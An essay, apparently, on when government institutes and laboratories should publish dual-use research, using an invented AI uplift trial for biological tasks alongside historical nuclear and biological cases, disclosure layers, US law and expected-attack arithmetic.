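# When governments and laboratories should publish research on weapons and dangerous capabilities

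## The decision to publish and what it covers

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for protection or civilian benefit, but also to make weapons or cause other serious harm. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, give the standard example, in which work that leads to a life-saving vaccine may also help someone engineer a pathogen for a terrorist attack. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), American policy first concentrated on physics and engineering, with nuclear physics as the classic case, and turned to biology later. In 2001 Australian researchers reported making a mousepox virus so virulent that it killed even vaccinated mice, and that October someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. Some readers found useful knowledge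 about infectious disease in the mousepox paper, while others saw a roadmap for terrorists. Tests of what AI models can do now raise the same difficulty, because a published result informs both the people who would guard against a dangerous model and the people who would misuse it.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) test new AI models. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an institute recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and gives them a task that a maker of biological weapons would also have to master, using a harmless organism. Fifty people have only the internet to help them, and ten of them finish. The other fifty also have a new AI model, and twenty of them finish. The developer plans to start selling the model in three weeks. The institute can publish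 the whole study, issue a short warning, brief a few officials privately or say nothing.

A test of this kind is a capability evaluation: a test of what an AI model can do, here in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattack. It measures uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that a piece of information or an AI model gives, compared with what was already available. Written out:

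uplift = P(success with the model and existing sources) − P(success with existing sources alone)

In the invented trial, the difference is 0.40 − 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The baseline matters as much as the model's own score. If an older model that anyone can download already brought novices to 36 per cent (also an invented figure), the new one would add only four points. A warning about the new model would then come too late, because the older one would already provide most of the improvement.

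Whether 20 points is a lot depends partly on what the developer or the government has promised. Either may have set a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or postponing a release. Developers report their safety tests in a system card, published with a new model. If the developer has run a similar test, it may publish its own account whatever the institute decides.

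*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. False information also does damage, but the institute's concern here is a correct result. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, a general idea from which a well-prepared person can work out the details. He also describes an attention hazard, the risk that publication points adversaries to a method or weapon they had overlooked, even if it gives no details. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to search through, he argues, and a pointer to a potent one shortens the search even when the method is already in the open literature. A one-sentence warning that a certain model helps novices with a certain task can therefore be a hazard even without instructions, because it names a tool and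 a use for it.

### Five layers of disclosure

The institute has five separate things it can release or withhold, so a single choice between publishing and secrecy is too coarse. It can release each one without releasing the one below it.

| Layer | What the institute would release | What it could still hold back |
|---|---|---|
| That a study took place | A line in its annual report: it tested the model for biological risk | Whether the novices did any better |
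| The overall finding | The model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task | How it tested, and so the means of judging the claim |
| The method | 100 novices in two equal groups, one with the internet alone | The task itself, and where people got stuck |
| The details | The task, and the steps at which the model made the difference | The questions that novices typed and the answers they received |
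| The data | Full transcripts, laboratory logs and scores for each person | Nothing |

Scientists have sometimes announced a finding while withholding its sensitive details. In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Health announced a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic data because nobody then knew of an antidote to the new toxin. Doctors could still learn of the danger from the announcement. Existing antitoxins later turned out to block the toxin, the National Academies report, so the original reason for withholding the data no longer applied. Evans and colleagues describe a similar request from 2011, when a US advisory board asked that two papers on the H5N1 influenza virus omit key steps.

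The table orders the layers by how much information they contain, which is not a measure of danger. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it likelier that somebody else will try to repeat it and succeed. The bare finding may be the most valuable part for a state with good physicists, while an untrained person who is stuck partway through a procedure learns little from the finding and a great deal from the details. The institute therefore has to judge each layer by who would read it.

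Withholding information also has drawbacks at every layer. In a joint statement in the early 2000s, editors of the major life-science journals committed to publishing research in enough detail for others to reproduce it, but accepted that an editor would occasionally have to modify or refuse a paper on security grounds. The National Academies add that the editors had no agreed guidelines for deciding when to do this, and that there were still none as of 2017. If an institute releases its finding without its method, outsiders can't discover a badly chosen comparison group and have to take the institute's word for the result.

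The institute may also lose control of the upper layers. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, warned that by the time researchers submit a manuscript, they have often already shared much of its content at conferences and in conversations with colleagues. The institute's position is worse, since 100 volunteers know that the study took place and what they had to do in it. Confidentiality agreements may help for a while. But it makes sense for the institute to decide which layers to protect when it designs the trial, since much of the top layer and some of the details may already have leaked by the end.

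### Who would use the result, and for what

The public, journalists and legislators mainly need to know the finding and enough about the method to believe it. That is enough for them to press the developer for safeguards, choose another product or support a change in the law. Knowing the steps of a laboratory procedure would hardly help them do any of this.

Defenders need more than a bare finding, which would alarm them without showing them where to look. They are the people who work to prevent an attack or limit its damage: vaccine researchers, public health laboratories, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the developer's own safety staff. If they learn that the model gets novices past one particular obstacle, they can watch for purchases connected with that obstacle, or train the model to refuse questions about it.

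Allied governments could repeat the test on models that their own companies build and compare the results. They would want the method and the details, but the institute can share both privately. So not everything that allies gain from the study is a benefit of *publishing* it.

A rival state that already employs trained biologists would gain little from help meant for novices, but it would learn how capable the developer's models have become, how well the institute can measure them, and which dangers worry the institute's government. The rival might then copy the test and tighten control of its own models, which would benefit everyone if the danger is a disease that crosses borders. But it might also ask why a foreign government is running trials of weapons-related tasks.

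Terrorists are the readers who most resemble the novices in the trial. A small group with no laboratory experience would learn from the finding alone that a model is worth trying. If the details were also published, the group would learn which part of the work to give the model. Criminals would matter more if the evaluation concerned cyberattacks, which can be profitable. How much either group gains from publication depends on what it could have learned by using the model, which may be a lot once the model is on sale.

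The sharpest conflict is therefore over the details, which defenders and attackers want for opposite reasons. The public has a claim mostly to the finding and the method, and the main risk of publishing those is an attention hazard, meaning that publication draws attention to a dangerous idea.

### Where the law starts

American law has no single rule for all this. The default depends on the field.

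For nuclear weapons, the default is secrecy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets out the category defined by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers information on how to design, make or use atomic weapons, produce special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and use that material to generate energy, except where the government has declassified the information or removed it from the category. Officials classify most government secrets under a presidential order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted data*, however, information in this category is classified "when originated or by operation of the law", so it is secret from the start unless the government acts to release it. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* places this system outside the one that executive orders establish for other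 secrets.

A Department of Energy pamphlet traces the category to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the 1954 act replaced. The 1954 act added another category, "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified despite the name. It relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, and the Energy and Defense departments share responsibility for it.

Federally funded basic research, by contrast, is open by default under the Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".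 Where national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and it must consider whether to classify the work before it awards the grant. The agency may impose no other restriction on reporting the work unless a statute provides for one. The Atomic Energy Act is such a statute, so a university physicist could not rely on the directive to publish a bomb design.

The administration had evidence to support such an open rule. A 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson of Cornell University, had found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed only a minor share. In practice, the directive leaves no official category between "classified" and "free to publish". Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, drew that conclusion in a 2005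 editorial that the National Academies quote. He argued that officials may advise against publishing a paper, and deserve a thoughtful hearing, but cannot forbid it merely because they find it sensitive.

Universities still use the directive's definition, as Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) shows. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) still describes American research as open, but also calls for automated security vetting of proposals and closer tracking of who receives federal money. Those measures affect who may do research more than what researchers may publish.

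In the life sciences, the government relies on its position as funder. Almost any biological result could count as dual-use, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government created in 2005, focused on "dual use research of concern", meaning work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. The board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies report two interpretations of that number, either that there was no significant problem or that dangerous papers were being missed. Journals do not pool figures on the papers they refuse or change for security reasons, so there is not enough evidence to tell which is right.

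The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the rules built on that category. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways, such as spreading more easily or defeating a vaccine, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. If a project might meet this definition, an independent body must review it before an agency funds it. The negative consequences can include information hazards, so what a result would reveal can count against a project before anyone does the experiment.

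The policy is mild on publication itself. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, states on its page about the policy that the government does not intend to impede publishing. Grant conditions are stricter. Researchers may have to accept limits on sharing information, or notify journals early, as part of a risk-reduction plan, and an institution that breaks its obligations can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH (2026), the main federal funder of medical research, says in its notice on the policy that agencies have 120 days to issue guidance, a period that ends in mid-November 2026. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until NIH's own requirements are in place.

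None of these regimes fits the institute's study well, even if the institute is American. Its volunteers handled a harmless organism, and the life-science policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern takes part. NSDD-189 deals with research grants to universities and laboratories, so it is an awkward match for a government's own test of a company's product. If the institute had asked whether the model could help design an atomic bomb, some of the model's answers might have been Restricted Data as soon as it produced them. A 2026 US order on classified AI testing is now also relevant. Still, for a result like the one in the invented trial, the older rules leave the decision to publish mostly to the institute.

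The institute first has to estimate what an adversary would learn from the result beyond what he could already find or try for himself. It weighs this against what publication would gain, including whether the result may reassure or deter other states. It then has to consider what people who know of the test will conclude if no result appears. With those estimates, it can settle on a rule for publication, which for its next evaluation it could fix before seeing the result. It can also choose whether to release the result in full, with passages removed, to vetted readers only, or after a delay. For an AI model, it must also decide which facts about the evaluation to include in the public account. It is a separate question whether the institute should be making this decision at all, and who outside it could check that it had decided well.

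## Estimating what an adversary would learn

A publication can help an adversary by showing that something is possible, which route to it works, how to carry out the steps, or which routes fail.

Evidence that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible was enough to set off government programmes in 1939. That March, a French team under Frédéric Joliot reported that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits, and in April the team estimated that each split released three to four. Those neutrons could split other nuclei, so a chain reaction began to look feasible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how George Thomson then decided to warn the British government, while in Germany one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. The French team had not explained how to make a bomb, and its estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5).

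A year later Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had a paper ready in which he argued that neutrons in a reactor would turn uranium-238, the common form of the metal, into a new element that would itself split (plutonium). Weart calls the paper a prescription for the easiest way to an atomic bomb, although Turner did not realise this. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, persuaded him to delay publication.

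Most people think of dangerous information as instructions, such as an engineering drawing, a laboratory protocol or, in the institute's case, the answers that got novices past an obstacle. Knowledge of failures attracts less attention, but it can save a programme a great deal of time. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. A later programme that knows which method works can fund only that one. If the institute reports that the model did not help with a task, a terrorist group similarly learns not to waste time using it for that task.

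Different adversaries lack different things. A state with an established weapons programme knows what is possible and employs people who can work out the steps, so it gains mainly from learning which routes a rival took and which it abandoned. A state that is only thinking of starting a programme may want evidence that the investment will produce something. A terrorist group with a few science graduates may never have considered the weapon at all. If it has, it is probably stuck on the practical work and on getting materials.

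Written information does little to make up for a lack of practical experience. James Frank, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, told officials in the late 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. He said many people after the Second World War had believed that the secret of the bomb could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University that published his remarks, connects them with tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and by working beside others who have it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths.

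An AI model complicates this because it can try to answer questions about an experiment that has gone wrong, which a printed protocol can't do. If it answers well, it replaces part of the help an experienced colleague would have given. For that reason, the institute observed people at work in its trial instead of grading the model's written answers.

### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

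Defenders read publications too, so publishing may reduce the danger or increase it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine which. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a result that would increase misuse might still be worth publishing.

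Estimating what attackers would gain from a paper involves asking whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read research at all, how much they would have to add to what the paper provides, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge to attack. For example, the design of a detector can show how to evade it.

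These questions suggest that publication most helps actors of intermediate skill, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Actors with very little skill can't apply the result, and those with a great deal would have found it unaided. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers release. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have reached will help even very capable actors, while ready-made code for breaking into a computer will help people who could not have written it.

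Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that most of it is already in the literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Events in 1939 support excluding the first argument. When Szilard's circle asked Joliot's team by telegram to hold back further results, the French refused, partly because they thought laboratories everywhere were working on the question and would never keep to a pact. They also believed, from an inaccurate news release, that Americans had already made the main finding public. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia University in New York, was doing that kind of experiment, and it had been willing to wait.

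The estimate should count existing literature, because an attacker can read it whether or not the new paper is published, but it should leave out guesses about what others might publish next. Small additions do accumulate, however. If every laboratory justifies its paper by pointing to earlier ones, the literature may end up containing something that nobody would have agreed to publish in a single paper.

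The same questions about what people already know and can use apply to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: how many extra people will work on a solution after hearing of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place. Software does well on all three. A programmer can often repair a flaw within weeks, and an automatic update then carries the repair to millions of machines. Locks do badly because repairs can require replacing hardware. When a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in buildings all over the world. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons to improve, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

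"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", written after OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which a software update can't fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, relying on people's trust in a familiar voice.

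The institute's result is different because part of the defence depends on one company, the model's developer. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can change what the model will answer for every user at once. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer can't take back the copies. The same finding could therefore be fairly safe to publish about a hosted model and dangerous to publish about a downloadable one.

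### A formula for the change in expected attacks

The estimate becomes easier to argue about when someone writes it down. Let N be the number of groups that might attempt an attack, p₀ each group's yearly chance of succeeding without the publication, and p₁ its chance afterwards:

change in expected attacks per year = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 50 such groups, and that publication raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent a year. The change is 50 × 0.0005, or 0.025 attacks a year, which is one extra attack every 40 years. If publication also prompts a defence that lowers each group's chance to 0.09 per cent, the change is 50 × (−0.0001), or −0.005 attacks a year, so publication prevents one attack every 200 years.

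This version of the formula assumes that the number of groups stays the same, but an attention hazard works by increasing that number. The fuller form, N₁p₁ − N₀p₀, accounts for changes in both the number of groups and their chances. In the invented example, six new groups are enough to cancel everything the defence achieved.

| Invented case | Groups | Yearly chance for each | Expected attacks a year | Change |
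|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 50 | 0.10% | 0.0500 | none |
| Publication, no new defence | 50 | 0.15% | 0.0750 | +0.0250 |
| Publication and a new defence | 50 | 0.09% | 0.0450 | −0.0050 |
| The same, with six new groups | 56 | 0.09% | 0.0504 | +0.0004 |

Timing matters just as much. If the defence takes two years to arrive, publication adds 0.05 expected attacks in the meantime. The defence then prevents 0.005 a year, so it needs another ten years to offset that increase. An institute that expects a long delay has a strong reason to tell defenders first.

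Averaging across groups can also obscure which ones become more dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone implies that most groups will gain nothing from a given paper. The whole rise of 0.025 could come from five groups whose chances each go up by half a percentage point, while the other 45 can't use the result or don't need it. In that case, it would be useful to identify the five and work out what they would need from the paper.

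The institute can't simply put its trial result into the formula, however. Suppose an attack has four stages and an untrained group has a one in five chance of succeeding at each, again with invented figures. If the stages are independent, its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent. A model that raises the chance at one stage from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the total to 0.32 per cent, so the 20-point uplift in the trial adds only 0.16 of a percentage point to the overall chance. If the group has no way of getting a necessary material, its overall chance is zero, however good the advice. Publishing the trial would add less than the model itself does, since a group could soon try the model on its own.

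Attacks of this kind are too rare for anyone to measure a change from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent. The formula also leaves out casualties. A vaccine that halves the casualties of an attack is valuable even if the number of attacks stays the same, so a full comparison would multiply each term by the expected harm. The formula is useful for showing which assumption a decision depends on. For example, two officials who disagree about publishing may find that they agree about the attackers and differ only over whether the developer will fix the model.

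### Nuclear cases

Szilard's best-known success concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption at Columbia and found it was very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, could work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, came to agree with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep it secret.

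German physicists made their own measurements, decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart wrote that publication of the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a similar account by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in discussing whether governments should classify AI research.

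Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that story. They reread the German reports and used modern data to recalculate the wartime measurements of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, expressed in millibarns per nucleus. The value for pure carbon is about 3.2. The best American graphite of 1942 was at 4.1, and the German graphite that Walther Bothe tested in January 1941 was at 7.7. Bothe had reported 9.2, mainly because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The German graphite was still worse than the American because it contained far more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

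Bothe blamed the carbon when boron impurities caused much of the problem. He measured the impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but some of the boron escaped in the burning. Fermi ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of him. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron in April 1941, and a German army review acknowledged it in February 1942. The army still rejected graphite because it judged that nobody could make it much purer in practice. Germany was short of the coke used to make graphite, and its steel industry needed what there was. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest wartime priority for their orders.

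Publication would have given the Germans the American figure of 3.0 millibarns, which Park and colleagues think Fermi reached partly through errors that happened to cancel the effect of impurities. Werner Heisenberg had predicted exactly that figure in 1939, so the American measurement would have given Bothe good reason to suspect his sample. It might have saved the Germans the few months that Hanle took, but it would not have given them purer coke. On this evidence, the secret was worth much less against Germany than people usually claim. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion about Szilard's secrecy campaign as a whole, that its success was limited or ambiguous.

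There are still two arguments for Pegram's decision. First, Weart notes that Soviet scientists also did not take carbon seriously at first, and that the French physicists who escaped to England led the British away from it. We can't infer from the recalculation of German graphite how a published number would have affected the Soviets. Second, Pegram could not have known about German coke supplies. He knew that the number might help an enemy and that the people who needed it already had it, so withholding it did little harm.

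In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which became known as the Smyth Report. It did so partly because it expected scientists to talk anyway. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces an official's account of the debate, apparently by Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to this account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had come to see a carefully prepared statement as the "lesser evil" compared with reckless statements by independent scientists.

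Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on rules for what the history could contain. An item had to be important for understanding the project, or else of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. It also had to pass one of four further tests:

- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded;
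- it had no real bearing on the production of bombs;
- a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last test is an early attempt to judge numerically whether an adversary would find the result anyway. The second test reflects the fact that Hiroshima had already shown an atomic bomb was possible. Smyth recalled, in an account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that Tolman had checked the final draft against the rules paragraph by paragraph.

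*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) says that the Smyth Report's editors removed the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and almost everything about the bomb's mechanism. Groves's reason was that the average scientist would find this work extremely difficult without supplies he could not get. The editors kept the basic nuclear physics. They were right to protect the practical knowledge that outsiders would have found hardest to acquire.

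The weakness of their rules was that they tested one item at a time, when several guessable items can together show an adversary which approach to take. Some critics argued in 1945 that the broad outline was the dangerous part, since anyone who took the right approach would discover the details. A competent physicist could have listed the possible ways to make bomb material, but he could learn from the history which ones had worked. It also disclosed the graphite route that Pegram had protected. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Columbia group had concluded by June 1940 that graphite and uranium would probably be the easiest way to produce a chain reaction.

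The Soviets translated Smyth's book quickly and carefully. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, found that the translators had compared editions, because their text kept a sentence that the Americans had deleted from the later one. But the Soviets also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, so the leaders of their programme already knew much more than Smyth was allowed to print. The translation may have mattered more for people lower down, because a government can give a published book to any engineer but has to guard stolen documents closely. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn borrowed a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners. The Soviet case therefore gives little support to the view that the book revealed the secret of the bomb, but the book may have made an existing programme easier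 to staff.

In 1964, Livermore tested how much a newcomer could learn from open literature by asking two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined the following year, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists had recent doctorates, no background in weapons and access to the laboratory's computers. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb. The National Security Archive reports that the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that a committee member's facial expression would not reveal that they were on the right track.

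By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a complete design for a plutonium bomb. Frank later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. They could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but they chose plutonium partly because it was a more interesting problem. They pointed out that, unlike their wartime predecessors, they knew a bomb was possible and could read what others had published since 1945 on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

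Secrecy about bomb design may still have had some effect. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have produced the design, since these three were in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. They also built nothing, and the experiment's estimate for the plants to produce plutonium was about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. A state that could afford the plants could also find three good physicists, so a published design would have saved it a few years of their work at most. A terrorist group without the plants would still have lacked the plutonium. Publication would therefore change p in the formula only slightly in either case, although a group that had stolen plutonium would be a serious exception.

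The US government still withholds even the bibliography from the public copy of Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), although every item in it was openly published. This makes sense because three able people had spent years finding out which of thousands of publications were useful, and the list would show a newcomer which ones to read.

### Biological cases

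Knowledge and skill make up more of the barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, because an attacker can produce the material without a plant that costs millions. Defenders can also do more against biological weapons, because research improves vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance.

The Australian scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus were looking for a way to sterilise mice, a serious farm pest. Their 2001 paper in the *Journal of Virology* showed that a genetic change could make a virus overcome vaccination, and how to make that change. Since they had discovered this by accident, another laboratory might well have done the same. Mousepox does not infect humans, and nobody has publicly shown that a similar change would have the same effect in a human disease. To harm people, a group would have needed a human virus and real expertise in handling it, which in 2001 left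 few candidates outside state programmes. Defenders learned that they should not rely on vaccination alone. Publishing was probably the better choice, but a large state programme would have gained the most from the paper, and outsiders know least about what such a programme would have discovered without it.

In 2005 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which had killed around 50 million people. They published the work in *Science*, while another team published the last of the virus's gene sequences in *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the research beforehand and supported publication, six years before it asked for cuts to the H5N1 papers. The 1918 virus was undoubtedly dangerous to people, but defenders were better placed than with most pathogens. They had flu vaccines and antiviral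 drugs, and many people had some immunity from later strains descended from the 1918 virus. Knowing what had made it so deadly could also help defenders recognise the next dangerous strain.

The argument against publication has grown stronger since 2005 because the gene sequences stay public while the skill needed to use them becomes more common. If only a few dozen laboratories can exploit a paper in its first year, many more may be able to 20 years later, and its authors can't withdraw it. An estimate of p₁ for the year of publication is therefore too low for later years unless defences improve at the same pace.

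Experts disagreed about whether the horsepox paper would teach an adversary anything new. In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. They wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which no longer occurs in nature and which only two laboratories officially hold. Critics objected that the paper made restricting access to smallpox samples less effective, because it showed that someone could make the virus without one. Defenders replied that specialists had assumed this since 2002, when another team synthesised the much smaller polio virus.

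Both sides have a point, because they have different readers in mind. A poxvirus specialist learned little about what was possible, but a government official or a terrorist who did not follow the field may have learned a lot. The published methods also told readers more than the fact that the work could be done. Evans had decades of experience with these viruses, though, so his success does not show that a beginner could repeat it. The best defence was fairly centralised, because companies that sell DNA can check what customers order, and the paper gave them a concrete reason to do so. But a single supplier that doesn't check leaves a gap. Evans's team could have told the suppliers and health authorities without publishing the method, so the case for printing it in full looks weak.

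The clearest evidence of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. After the Taliban fled Kabul in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought a computer there that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It held a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy" drew its attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials. He did not say which warnings he meant, but American officials had given many. In 1997, for example, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city.

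One memo can't establish that al-Qaeda would otherwise have overlooked these weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 had already been reported around the world. The project also achieved little. A recruit with scientific training spent several months trying to grow anthrax at a laboratory near Kandahar before the American-led invasion ended the work. The warnings also helped build support for the national stockpile of medicines that the United States set up in 1999. In the formula, the same speeches may have raised N and lowered the harm from an attack.

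The weapons caught Zawahiri's attention because they were supposed to be easy to make. Officials could have argued for a stockpile without saying so on television. An institute that needs to warn the public about a model faces a similar choice of words, because a would-be attacker learns more from "gives substantial help to people with no training" than from "needs stronger safeguards before release".

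## Publishing to reassure and publishing to deter

Governments and companies also publish dangerous results to change how others see them. A government might reassure its audience by showing that its work on germs is defensive, or deter a rival by showing what the rival would face in a conflict. Either benefit might justify giving attackers some help, but publishing achieves neither unless the audience believes what it reads.

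### When good news is believable

A developer that wants to sell a model would like the public to stop worrying about it, whether or not the model is safe. Favorable safety results therefore reduce fear only if outsiders can check them and believe that the developer would have published unfavorable ones too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the public sees a 30 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The institute has a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes one time in five. If the institute runs the test once and reports a pass, the chance of danger falls to about 8 per cent:

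P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.08

Suppose instead that it runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes only one that the model passed. A dangerous model has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of the five, so the published pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 22 per cent. The report is accurate in both cases, but readers who don't know how many tests were run can't tell which figure applies, and suspicious readers will assume the higher one.

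The calculation also assumes that the institute reported the pass honestly. If readers think it would announce a pass whatever the result, their estimate stays at 30 per cent. To change it, they need to see the method, and preferably have somebody independent who can repeat the test. The institute's record also matters. Publishing a trial in which a model doubled the novices' success would not reassure readers, but it would make the institute's next favourable report easier to believe.

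### The secret biodefence projects of 2001

In the *New York Times* of 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret US projects that together imitated the main steps in building a biological arsenal. The US government then had to convince other countries that this work was defensive.

In 1997 the CIA began Clear Vision, a project on a Soviet bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. The agency had heard that at least one country was trying to buy the bomblet. When its spies could not get one, the agency built a copy. Battelle, a military contractor, ran two sets of tests to see how the copy scattered its contents in different atmospheric conditions. The copy had no fuse, and the tests used harmless substances that behave like germs.

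In the second project, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, identifies the project as Project Bacchus and the agency behind it as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The experts wanted to show how easily a terrorist could build such a plant, and to find out whether a small one gives off detectable signs. This plant also made only harmless stand-ins.

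The Defense Intelligence Agency's Project Jefferson included a plan to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into the anthrax microbe, and reported in *Vaccine* in 1997 that the new strain resisted Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers and wanted to know whether the American vaccine, which was different, would protect against the new strain. It asked Russia for a sample, did not get one, and planned to make the strain itself. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) on the day the story appeared, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody had yet produced the strain and that legal reviews were continuing.

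The Russians had published their work openly and described it as peaceful. The article alarmed the Pentagon instead of reassuring it, because the Americans could not examine the strain to check that claim.

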